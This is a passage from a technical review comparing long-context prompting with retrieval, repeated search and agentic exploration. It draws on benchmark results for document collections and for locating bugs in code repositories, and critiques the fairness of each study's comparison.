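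They conclude that telling similar documents apart, and not length alone, is the main bottleneck. Their own experiment can't quite establish this, because each larger collection is both longer and more mixed. The study by Lee and colleagues also supports the conclusion, since a single look-alike cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's MuSiQue score by more than half. The two studies used different models and scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the content of the extra text matters more than its amount.

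### Position, and what newer models have outgrown

Researchers found that the accuracy of 2023 models depended on where in the prompt the answer was. The models used documents at the beginning and end well but often missed those in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". If this pattern were still strong, a model's accuracy on a prompt containing a whole repository would depend heavily on the order of the files.

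The GraphWalks scores put a rough limit on how much of a long prompt Mythos 5 could be overlooking. A node's parents can be anywhere in the list, so a model that overlooked part of the prompt would miss the parents listed there. Mythos 5 scored an F1 of 97.5 on parents at a million tokens, which would mean it missed about 5% of them if every error were an omission. Any overlooked region in the middle must therefore be small, at least for plain lookups of exact names. Opus 4.8's score of 83.3 corresponds to missing up to 29%, which leaves room for a sizeable overlooked region, though the score doesn't show whether the errors cluster anywhere. Position can still matter in repository prompts, where the model has to recognise from a description of the bug that a file is relevant.

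Some older warnings no longer apply to the best models. These models find isolated facts almost perfectly, and Mythos 5 also finds several scattered facts at 256,000 tokens, though in four of its five runs it got one node wrong in a single problem. Longer chains of lookups remain harder. All four models in Anthropic's comparison scored more than 11 points lower on breadth-first search at a million tokens than at 256,000. The 79.4 figure is from June 2026 and probably no longer current, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

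The case is weaker for distractors. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the strongest model Lin and colleagues tested was Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may well resist distractors better, but a high GraphWalks score is not evidence of this. The nodes in GraphWalks have random names and all its links are true, so a model never has to decide which of two plausible documents to believe.

### Fixed text and working agents

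None of the tests from needle-in-a-haystack to LongBench v2 requires a model to gather information, act on it and check the results, as an agent must. For example, in a LongBench v2 question about a code repository, the model chooses among statements about the code but doesn't have to change the code.

Anthropic has shifted its long-context reporting towards agent tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, both use ProgramBench instead of GraphWalks as the only test under "Long context". In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way, without internet access or decompiling tools. Anthropic uses 166 of the 200 tasks because the original program fails too many of the hidden tests on the other 34. The score is the share of hidden tests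 that the new program passes.

In the September ProgramBench figures, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6%, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%. Anthropic defends using ProgramBench by saying that the runs use up to the full million-token window and that the tasks resemble practical work. Both points are fair, but scores also depend on programming skill and on how well the agent checks its code against the original. The gaps between models are much smaller than on GraphWalks. In Anthropic's July figures, Mythos 5 scored 84% after one session and Opus 4.8 scored 80%, a gap of 4 points, while the same two models were 11.3 points apart on GraphWalks breadth-first search at a million tokens.

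ProgramBench also differs in where the text in the context window comes from. Much of it builds up as the agent runs the program on some input, reads the output, and writes and revises code in response. A model that does well can evidently use a long record of its own exploration.

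## Document collections: long prompts compared with retrieval and search

Researchers can compare long prompts directly with retrieval by asking a model the same questions about a set of documents twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once with only the passages that a search returns. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Most of these studies use its simplest form, a single search with the question itself as the search text.

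### LOFT

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind introduced the LOFT benchmark in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* Of its 35 datasets, 13 test finding text passages and six test answering questions from them. All the questions in a dataset share one collection, which holds every passage that any of them needs, plus random passages that bring it up to 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens. The researchers therefore used the answer key to choose some of the passages, but the retriever used for comparison searched the same collection, so the comparison was fair.

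The prompt opens with instructions, followed by the whole collection with a number before and after each passage, a few worked examples about the same collection, and finally the question. This order lets a provider process the collection once and reuse the result for later questions. It also gave better answers. When the researchers moved the question to the start, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average over 11 tests fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

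At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.77 at identifying the right passages, against 0.76 for Gecko, a model trained for retrieval. For question answering, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered either from 40 passages picked by Gecko or from a long prompt containing the full set of 328 to 1,222 passages. The scores below are based on whether the model's answer contains the reference answer word for word.

| Dataset | Type of question | Long prompt | Retrieval first |
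|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One fact | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TopiOCQA | Part of a conversation | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| QAMPARI | Many answers | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| QUEST | Many answers | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Each dataset has at most 100 test questions, so a gap of 0.05 is about five questions. Still, the pattern makes sense. For a multi-hop question like the one about the bridge, a single search has little chance of finding the page on the architect's birthplace, because the question doesn't name the architect. Questions with many answers favour the retriever, which is good at ranking every passage on a topic. Both methods also benefited from what the model already knew. With no documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 0.33 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on MuSiQue.

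Lee, Chen and colleagues thought long prompts might replace retrieval systems because users don't need to build or understand a separate search system, and early search errors can't affect later steps. The models had also matched a specialised retriever without any training for retrieval. But scores with long prompts fell at a million tokens, and on database questions long prompts did far worse than a system that wrote queries. The researchers also noted that a million tokens is tiny compared with real collections of millions or billions of documents.

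### Newer comparisons on small collections

Hamilton and colleagues found a clearer advantage for long prompts in their test on the manuals of three factory machines. Over 324 pairs of answers, the long prompt was right and semantic retrieval wrong in 52 cases, and the reverse happened in 27. The smaller of their two models scored 70.4% with the long prompt, while the larger scored 67.3% with semantic retrieval, so having all the evidence apparently helped more than using the larger model. The long prompt held about 248,000 tokens against 8,400 for semantic retrieval and cost 26 times as much per question, which they call a "token tax". For every method, the judge marked some answers wrong when the system had correctly replied that the manuals didn't contain the information.

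Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, studied why retrieval fails, using 609 news articles (about 1.2 million tokens) and questions that each require two to four facts from different articles. They split the articles into 6,296 chunks, and a retriever returned the ten closest in meaning to each question. Those ten included at least one necessary fact for 82% of questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19%.

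Most of this gap follows from arithmetic. Suppose a retriever finds each of $n$ facts with probability $p$, independently of the others. It finds at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$ and all of them with probability $p^n$. With $p=0.5$ and $n=3$, these probabilities are 87.5% and 12.5%, close to the measured figures. A retriever can therefore score well on a test that counts any relevant passage and still miss some of the evidence for most multi-hop questions.

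With these ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With a long prompt, the same models got 86%, 82% and 78%. This comparison greatly favours the long prompt, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. The retriever had to search all 609 articles, while the long prompt was compiled from the answer key and held every article with a necessary fact plus only 20 others, because the full collection is too large for a million-token window. The result shows that these models read well once somebody has found the articles, and that finding them with one search is hard.

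In their other, fairer test, the long prompt and the retriever both had the same 11 research papers. Each question concerned one paper, identified only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. On the 38 questions with an answer in the papers, five models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the long prompt and between 0.51 and 0.57 with the better of two retrieval set-ups, which gave the model three paragraphs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.13 higher with the long prompt, a difference of only about five questions. Three open models, tested on 200 questions, also did better with the long prompt.

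The long prompt seems to do better here because chunking removes context. A paragraph from the middle of a paper usually doesn't name the paper's authors, so a search for "Smith et al." can't match it. The models with retrieved paragraphs declined to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with the long prompt. The same tendency earned them points on questions that the papers didn't answer, which made the overall scores look tied. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) describes a similar pattern in LaRA, a larger comparison across 11 models, in which long prompts did better on reasoning and comparison, while retrieval did better at refusing when there was no answer. Retrieval may have done better at this partly because models given retrieved paragraphs refuse more often in general.

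### Evidence spread over a whole collection

A single search does worst when nearly every document matters. In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask questions such as which companies in a set of financial reports have basic earnings per share above their diluted earnings per share. To get reliable reference answers, they had three language models extract figures from each document, kept those on which a clear majority agreed, put them in a table and ran a database query. The tested models received only the original documents. The scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percent.

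| Collection size | Everything in the prompt | One-shot retrieval | Reading in chunks with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K tokens | 80.2 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| 1M tokens | 50.7 | 17.4 | 45.0 |
| 4M tokens | too long | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| 10M tokens | too long | 1.2 | 11.1 |

In the last column, the model reads the documents in order, rewrites a fixed-size set of notes after each chunk, and answers from the notes alone. The full prompt did better than this at both sizes where it was possible. Lu and colleagues call the note-taking approach more robust, which is true for collections over a million tokens, where a full prompt isn't possible. One-shot retrieval could not have done well on most of the larger collections, because it often returned fewer passages than there were documents.

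The way the researchers made their answer key suggests a better method than any in the table. Human annotators checked 1,000 records that models had extracted in each of two subject areas. They agreed with 94% and 99% of the records, and on review the models were right in every disputed case. A system that reads each report separately, fills in a table and queries it might therefore answer most of these questions correctly. Unlike the researchers, though, it would have to work out which figures to extract.

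The ranking is similar for long logs of an agent's past steps. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), models reading the full log usually beat versions with retrieval or a separate memory, because the answer depended on each earlier observation. Even so, at a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell below 40 and GPT-4.1's fell below 30.

### BrowseComp-Plus: a collection that cannot fit

Much of the disagreement over whether long prompts beat retrieval comes from conflating collections that fit in the context window with collections that don't. When a collection fits, a long prompt can compete with retrieval, though it has nearly always been compared with only a single search. Researchers can't test a full-context prompt on a collection that doesn't fit, so they can only compare ways of searching it. A win for long prompts on three manuals therefore doesn't conflict with good results for search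 agents on a large archive.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the second situation. It started from 1,266 deliberately obscure questions that normally require browsing the live web. OpenAI's o3 looked for web pages that support each answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer each question. This left 830 questions. The researchers then added misleading pages by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches and collecting the results from Google.

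The finished collection has 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words, or about 519 million words. By Google's conversion rate, that is roughly 650 to 865 million tokens, several hundred times the size of a current context window. An agent gets a search tool that returns five documents at a time and shows the first 512 tokens of each. Chen and colleagues tested keyword search and *vector search*, a semantic method that turns every text into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists.

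| Model | Keyword search | Vector search | Searches per question (vector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 6.0 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |

Repeated searches found far more of the necessary documents than a single search. With the full question as its only query, the vector retriever placed 47.7% of the necessary documents among its top 100 results. GPT-5 used the same retriever for about 22 searches of five results each. It saw at most about 109 documents, but these included 79.0% of the necessary ones, presumably because it could base each query on what it had just read.

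Chen and colleagues also skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the verified documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, up from 35.4% with search. Qwen3-32B, which is much worse at searching, went from 10.4% to 83.3%. Some of this accuracy was guaranteed, because the students had removed questions that the documents couldn't answer. But GPT-4.1's gain is still a good measure of how much of the task is finding the documents.

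### Searching the text directly

A retriever gives an agent a short ranked list of results, and the agent never sees the rest of the collection. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues instead gave agents the raw files and ordinary command-line tools, mainly grep, a program that prints every line containing a given string of text. With these tools and no prebuilt index, an agent can search for a name, narrow the matches to those that also mention a year, and read only the lines around a match.

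On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% with direct access to the documents, against 69.0% with vector search. The agent with direct access correctly answered 176 questions that the vector-search agent missed, and missed 76 that the vector-search agent got right. In 59 of those 176 cases, the vector-search agent had found every necessary document but still answered wrongly. It may have seen only the opening of some of them, since the benchmark's standard tool cuts documents off at 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues had found that a tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%, so part of the gain from direct access probably comes from being able to read further. The two Claude agents also ran in different harnesses, which may account for some of the difference.

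In a test of 100 questions with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, the direct-access agent found on average 28.0% of the documents listed as necessary, while vector search found 56.7%. Yet the direct-access agent answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% for vector search. A human-made list of evidence can evidently overstate $s_u$, the part of the environment that a task requires. If a question describes a person by five clues, two of them may be enough to identify the person, and the agent can stop there.

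Li and colleagues report an even larger lead on multi-hop questions, 83.0% against 52.3% for the best retrieval agent. But their agent ran on Sonnet 4.6 and its rivals on open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the lead may have little to do with how they searched. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, removed this difference by running every method on GPT-5.4 nano. On BrowseComp-Plus, direct text search still scored highest, with 63.0% against 48.2% for vector search and 30.5% for keyword search. But vector search led on each of four sets of multi-hop questions over 20 million Wikipedia passages, by 0.6 to 7.2 points.

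Text search seems to work well for obscure questions full of exact details. Vector search works better for short questions about well-known subjects, because the question may be worded differently from the article.

Kim and colleagues also built a search tool, IndexAct, that scored 73.5% on BrowseComp-Plus and beat both methods on all four multi-hop sets. An agent can ask for all documents with "bridge" close to "1874", for example, and receives a name for that set and the number of documents in it, but no text. It can then narrow the set, combine it with another or ask to read some passages. When the researchers told the agent only whether a set was empty, and not how many documents it held, accuracy on 100 questions dropped from 74% to 62%.

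### What happens as the collection grows

Direct text search works poorly on larger collections. Li and colleagues doubled BrowseComp-Plus to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated web pages, and Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points while its tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of tool calls on 20 questions. No whole number of right answers out of 100 gives 37.5%, but 30 out of 80 does, so the figure may exclude those 20 questions, in which case the real accuracy is lower. Every match for a common word enters the agent's context, and the number of matches grows with the collection.

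Systems with an index decline much less as the collection grows. IndexAct's score stayed between 70% and 74% as Kim and colleagues expanded the collection from 100,000 to 800,000 documents, with little change in the amount of text in the agent's context. Chen and colleagues added enough web pages to reach 9.8 million documents, almost 100 times the original number. The share of necessary documents that appeared in the vector retriever's top 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6%, a modest loss for such an increase. They tested full agents at this size with only two weak models, so their test doesn't show how much a strong agent would lose.

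The largest collection so far is in *CORE* (2026), by Vuong, Pham and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm. Their harness uses vector search to find passages of about 1,000 tokens, then shows the agent only the most relevant snippet of each. They report higher accuracy than two earlier harnesses with all three models they tried, on collections of 100,000, 6 million and 553 million documents. However, the test on the largest collection has only 57 questions.

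### Repeated search on collections that would fit

Hardly any studies compare a strong model reading an entire collection that fits in its context window with the same model searching that collection repeatedly, though this comparison would be the most useful. Some studies of search agents use collections of about the right size but don't test the long prompt.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), by Sen, Kasturi and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers, compared text search with vector search on 116 questions about chat histories, using ten combinations of model and harness. Each history had 39 to 66 sessions and would probably fit in a million-token prompt. When the search results appeared directly in the agent's context, text search scored higher in all ten combinations, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the harness wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open, vector search scored higher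 in five.

These results depend heavily on the harness. With text search, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the researchers' own harness and 76.7% in Claude Code. In a second experiment with apparently the same set-up, it scored 94.0% in Claude Code. This 17-point difference between runs is larger than eight of the ten gaps between the search methods. The researchers' own harness also shows the agent 15 vector-search results at the start of every run, so even its text-search runs include some vector search. When Sen and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant sessions, accuracy changed little with either method, and neither was consistently ahead.

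Repeated search can also lose much of its token saving over a long prompt. *LMEB* (2026) tested an agent that searched stored conversations with grep. The agent did better than retrievers based on much smaller models, but it used an average of 80,300 tokens on single-hop questions and 208,600 on multi-hop ones. The multi-hop figure is not far below the 248,000 tokens that Hamilton and colleagues needed to load all three manuals.

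*LongR* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It trains a model to look up and use evidence in a full prompt as it reasons. On LongBench v2, the trained model had higher overall accuracy than both one-shot retrieval and an agent that searched repeatedly. *LongR* argues that passages similar to the question often lack the surrounding text needed to connect them, and that the quality of an agent's queries limits its answer. But some of the one-shot baselines answered without written reasoning, so part of the advantage may come from the reasoning and the extra training rather than from having the full text.

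## Codebases: finding where a bug is

For code, the counterpart of finding the right documents is *bug localisation*, working out which files, functions or lines have to change to fix a reported fault. For the leap-year bug, that means getting from a complaint about wrong dates to the faulty helper function in another file. The resolve rate also depends on every step after localisation, as *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) points out, so several research groups now score localisation separately.

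### How researchers score localisation

The answer key is usually the fix that the project's developers accepted. At file level, a system gets credit for naming a file that the fix changed. At function level it has to name the right function, and at line level the right lines. Most systems return a ranked list. If $G$ is the set of correct files and $R_k$ is the first $k$ files on the list, the common scores are:

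- Hit@k, or Acc@k, is the share of issues for which $R_k$ contains at least one correct file. *DPIAgent* (2026) uses this definition.
- Recall@k is the share of the correct files that appear in the first $k$, or $|R_k \cap G| / |G|$.
- The all-gold rate is the share of issues for which the system names every correct file.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the position of the first correct file, so first place earns 1 and fourth place 0.25.

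For systems that return an unranked set of files, researchers use F1, the score from GraphWalks, which also penalises wrong files.

The same answer can do well on some of these scores and less well on others. Jiang and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python charting library whose legends showed wrong values for large numbers. The developers fixed the bug by changing scales.py and utils.py. Gemini 1.5 Pro listed 14 files, with scales.py first and utils.py eleventh. The list's reciprocal rank and Hit@6 are both 1, but its Recall@6 is only 0.5. Jiang and colleagues describe both files as correctly identified, and both are on the list. But their system passes only the first six files to the model that writes the fix, so that model would not have seen utils.py.

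The choice of score matters most when a fix spans several files. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true of 14% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 80% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. A high Hit@k on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence of how well a system locates fixes that touch many files.

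Finding where a bug is is hard partly because bug reports describe symptoms. In *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026), one report concerns HBase, a database program that takes a safety copy of a table before restoring an older version. If the restore fails, HBase goes back to the safety copy and should then delete it, but the copy stays. The fault is in the function that should call the deletion function. It raises an error after a successful rollback, so it never reaches that call. The deletion function, which is the obvious place to look, works correctly. The report names no code. A text search ranked the faulty function 87th, an agent that explores code step by step ranked it 8th, and Samir and Rahman's own agents ranked it 1st. They presumably picked the example because it suits their system, but it shows that a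 search for matching words can miss a fault like this one.

### Naming files from a repository in the prompt

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model can name the right files after reading the code in one prompt. They gave the model the bug report and a trimmed copy of the repository, and asked it to analyse the root cause and then list every file that might be affected, most relevant first. They told it to include too many files rather than too few.

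The comparison method was the file-finding step of Agentless, a system that *A^2Agent* (2026) describes as a fixed pipeline. Agentless asks a model for suspicious files, then for classes and functions within them, then for lines, and the model never chooses what to look at next. Jiang and colleagues tested three versions of the file-finding step, using prompting, embeddings (the lists of numbers behind vector search), or both. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the language model throughout. The table shows each method's localisation errors on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, by the number of files it could name.

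| Method | 3 files | 6 files | 10 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, prompts only | 138 | 116 | not given |
| Pipeline, embeddings only | 165 | 119 | 102 |
| Pipeline, both | 135 | 88 | 66 |
| Repository in the prompt, one answer | 112 | 75 | 56 |
| Repository in the prompt, vote over eight answers | 100 | 62 | 47 |

Jiang and colleagues don't define an error. If an error is an issue for which the list was wrong, the error rates with six files are 17.6% for the combined pipeline, 15.0% for one answer from the long prompt and 12.4% for the vote. If an error is a correct file missing from the list, the rates are at most 15.4%, 13.2% and 10.9%, because 14% of the issues need more than one file and there are therefore at least 570 correct files. The relative gain is the same under both definitions. With one answer, the long prompt made about 15% fewer errors than the pipeline, and with the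 vote it made about 30% fewer.

The fairer comparison is the one without the vote, because Jiang and colleagues report no voted version of the pipeline. In that comparison, the long prompt makes 13 fewer errors in 500 issues, which could be luck, although it also leads with three files and with ten. Jiang and colleagues also had to rework the pipeline, which was built for other models, before it ran properly on Gemini. The experiment is decent evidence that a 2024 model could find files by reading about as well as a carefully engineered pipeline, and probably a little better. It doesn't compare reading with an agent that searches, because Agentless doesn't search.

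### Making the repository fit is a form of retrieval

Jiang and colleagues had to shrink each repository to under 2 million tokens before the model could read it. Removing tests, comments, built-in documentation and non-Python files was enough for 85.0% of the issues.

For the rest, the researchers gave Gemini the bug report and the repository's directory tree, with no file contents, and asked it to rank files and folders by relevance. They put files the model didn't mention at the end in random order, then added files from the top of the ranking until the window was full. These prompts contained 98.8% of the files that needed changing.

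The 98.8% figure overstates how well the ranking works, because the ranking was needed for only 75 of the 500 issues, those still too big after trimming. If 98.8% means that six issues lost a file they needed, and all six are among those 75, then the ranking failed on 8% of them. Some of the losses may have come from the trimming instead. Even 92% would be a good result from file names alone, but it wouldn't guarantee that the right files are kept.

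This step is retrieval, because the bug report decides which files the model sees. Jiang and colleagues mark the same dependence on the task with the subscript in $\mathcal{C}_p$. The ranking can be much less accurate than a search that returns six files, though, because it fills 2 million tokens and only has to avoid putting the faulty file near the bottom. It also doesn't rely on knowing which file is faulty, so it is a fair substitute for exploration.

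A smaller context window leaves less room for mistakes in choosing files. Even without comments and documentation, the repositories averaged about 1.4 million tokens, more than the current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can read. A developer repeating the experiment today would have to use file names to choose which files to include in many more cases.

Leaving out whole types of file is also a form of selection, and it works on SWE-bench Verified because the fixes there are to Python code. But in the 19 Ansible issues that Fattha and colleagues study, 14 of the 63 correct files are documentation pages. A prompt trimmed the same way would leave out most or all of those pages, so the model could name at most about four-fifths of the correct files.

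Another approach is to have the model read the whole repository in pieces. In *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization* (2026), models of 7 to 32 billion parameters read pieces of 16,000 tokens, either as raw source or as short summaries of each file, and a program merges their lists of suspected bug locations. This approach doesn't exclude any file because of its name, but it cuts off files longer than one piece, and the model never sees two distant files together.

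### When access to the files made results worse

Fattha and colleagues tested agents on Ansible, a tool that automates computer set-up. Its repository has about 3,400 Python files. They used 19 SWE-bench Pro issues from 2020 and built two more sets of 19 from 2025 and 2026. Each system had to name all the files that needed changing.

One baseline model saw only the text of the issue, which is close to the opposite of a full-context prompt, and had to rely on what it had learned about Ansible in training. In another set-up, a single agent could list folders, search and open files from a Python session. Fattha and colleagues propose a system in which a coordinator explores the repository once and sets up a specialist agent for each area, such as the command line or the documentation. For each issue, the coordinator sends out the specialists that seem relevant, and they search in parallel. Codex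 5.5 High, a commercial coding agent, served as an outside reference. The F1 scores below pool all the files in each set of issues.

| System | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no access to the code | 0.467 | 0.237 | 0.368 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 0.337 | 0.348 | 0.442 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no access to the code | 0.199 | 0.198 | 0.233 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, single agent | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
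| Claude Haiku 4.5, coordinator and specialists | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.521 |
| Codex 5.5 High | 0.422 | 0.365 | 0.434 |

On the 2020 issues, Sonnet did better blind than with the files, partly because of the answer key. Every system had instructions to include test files where relevant, and the agent, having looked through the test folders, often did. But the SWE-bench Pro key contains no test files, so each one counted as a mistake, even though the developers had changed or added tests in 17 of the 19 real fixes. Against a key with every file the developers touched, the agent scored 0.282 and the blind model 0.266.

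Memory probably explains some of it too. Without the files, Sonnet's score fell from 0.467 on the 2020 issues to 0.237 on the 2025 issues, while with the files it held steady. Fattha and colleagues can't rule out that the model had memorised file paths, though they also warn that the three sets differ in difficulty and that they built the later answer keys by a different rule. The F1 gains from file access in 2025 and 2026 are within the spread between runs. The difference is clearer in the all-gold count, the number of issues for which the model named every correct file. On the 2026 issues, Sonnet's count was 11.3 out of 19 with file access and 6.0 without it. Their conclusion that simple file access can hurt localisation holds for the old issues but, for Sonnet, seems not to hold for the recent ones.

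*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) offers stronger evidence that models already know popular repositories. It disguises each SWE-bench Verified repository without changing what the code does, and the share of issues that agents fix drops by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The agents also take more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps go to exploring the repository and locating the bug. A model given a long prompt benefits from familiarity as much as an agent does, and Jiang and colleagues did not control for it. Some of Gemini's success at naming files may therefore come from already knowing the layout of projects such as Django.

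The coordinator with specialists did well for a small model, but it used 18.6 million tokens on the 19 issues from 2020, nearly a million per issue. Codex used slightly more. These totals probably include the same text many times, since an agent's model re-reads its context at every step. Even so, an agent evidently doesn't always read less than one full-context prompt would hold.

Every system was bad at finding documentation that needed changing. The specialist systems and Codex missed 73% of these pages, compared with 15% to 44% for the various kinds of code. Nothing in a report about a command-line option indicates that a page describing the option also needs an update, so an agent has no reason to look there. A model with the documentation in its prompt might make the connection, which would be an advantage for full context, but Fattha and colleagues didn't test this.

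### An index against delegated text search

Coding agents look for code in two main ways. Some run vector searches on a prebuilt index of the files. Others run text searches on the live files, often through a *sub-agent*, a second agent that searches in its own context window and returns only a summary.

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 720 questions about 15 Python repositories of roughly 13,000 to 860,000 lines. Questions such as "how does this class check its input?" required the agents to find and explain code, not repair it. One agent could query the index repeatedly, look up the folder structure and open files. The other planned the work and could delegate text searches to a sub-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and agreed with a human panel on 84% of a sample of 800.

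| Model | Correct with index | Correct with delegated search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% |

A correct answer cost $0.32 with the index and $0.74 with delegated search. The index led by 19 points overall, but by about 9 without Gemini 3 Flash. Its lead shrank as repositories grew, though it was still 13.7 points on the judge's 100-point scale for SymPy, the largest. Delegated search did better only on Django.

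This result doesn't show that text search is worse than the index, because the agents also differed in whether they delegated the search. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues attributed 41.8% of the delegating agent's failures to the hand-off between planner and sub-agent, and in nine out of ten of those cases the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. Text search failed to find the right code 242 times, against 338 for the index. Some hand-off failures may hide searches that would also have failed, so the counts don't prove that text search finds more. But a single agent that searched the text and kept the results in its own context might have done considerably better, and the study doesn't include one.

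Results on locating bugs are mixed. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, SWE-Explore, in which agents that explored found the relevant lines better than classical retrieval did. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), models with fewer than 2 billion parameters found buggy files better with semantic search than with keyword search, and searching over several turns beat both a single search and plain retrieval. *LARGER* (2026) keeps the agent's own text searches but adds connected code to each result, such as code linked by a function call. This raised file-level Acc@5 by up to 10 points over the best competing agent. Across these studies, repeated search beat a single search, as it did for document collections, and small models in particular gained from a better search tool.

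### Files that agents never open

A long prompt has its clearest potential advantage when an agent fails to open the file it needs. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) measures how often that happens, using 427 cases from 25 repositories, each with the code frozen as it was before the real change. In 345 cases there are files to find: the tests related to a change, the other files a reviewer's comment concerns, the source file behind a failing test, or the further files an edit affects. In the other 82, the repository doesn't contain the answer, and the right response is to return nothing.

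Qin and Xie recorded agents working on 287 cases from the first three tasks. An agent using GPT-5.4 mini never touched a correct file in 35.2% of cases. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed to touch one in 27.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.3% with GPT-5.5. The agents looked at only three to six files per case on average, so many seem to have stopped early.

Retrievers and agents tend to miss different cases. The best embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, included at least one correct file in its list of 20 in 79.4% of cases. This retriever and an agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, both succeeded in 62.7% of cases, only the retriever in 16.7%, only the agent in 10.1%, and neither in 10.5%. An agent that started from the retriever's list and read all of it would thus have reached a correct file about nine times in ten. No retriever was best for everything. For failing tests, a map of the repository's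 structure had a Recall@20 of 0.837, compared with 0.505 for the smaller embedding model that had the best MRR overall.

Finding the right file can still leave most of the search for a bug to do. The median correct file is 515 lines long, and the relevant lines make up a median of 4.7% of their file. When Qin and Xie scored retrievers on lines instead of files, the best F1 was 0.028. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tested whether agents can find and fix bugs on their own, running four models on 100 repositories with 4,165 bugs in total. The agents read the files containing bugs far more often than they fixed the bugs.

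In a smaller experiment on 45 cases, Qin and Xie varied what an agent using GPT-5.5 saw at the start. The agent could list folders, search, read files and submit a final set of up to three files.

| Starting material | F1 of final files | Touched a correct file | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.322 | 51% | 3.7 |
| Random wrong files | 0.344 | 73% | 8.5 |
| Files from keyword-style search | 0.398 | 80% | 6.2 |
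| Files from a combined retriever | 0.397 | 80% | 5.4 |
| The correct files | 0.634 | 100% | 4.2 |

In the last row, the agent started with the correct files, taken from an answer key, and scored nearly twice as high as the agent that started with nothing. It still submitted some wrong files or left out correct ones. The oddest result came from the random files, which contained nothing useful. The agent that received them made more than twice as many tool calls and reached a correct file much more often, perhaps because it could see that it hadn't finished. Each case was run only once, so the small differences between the retrievers mean little.

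### The comparison nobody seems to have run

A prompt containing the full repository would include the files that these agents never opened, but many repositories in *Agent Retrieval Bench* are probably too large for a million-token window. The snapshots average about 25,700 chunks, which would fill that window at 40 tokens per chunk, and most chunks are likely longer.

For repositories that fit in one prompt, there appears to be no published test that compares a 2026 frontier model given the whole repository with an agent using the same model on the same bugs. Jiang and colleagues compared the long prompt with a fixed pipeline, using a 2024 model. Fattha and colleagues compared agents with a model that saw no code. The closest design is *ReCUBE* (2026), in which a model rebuilds one file of a repository, either from the rest of the repository in a single prompt or by exploring it with command-line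 tools. The comparison is well matched, but the task names the file to write, so there is no bug to find. *ReCUBE* also tests both conditions on only three models, all from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Devstral Small and Qwen3-Coder 30B).

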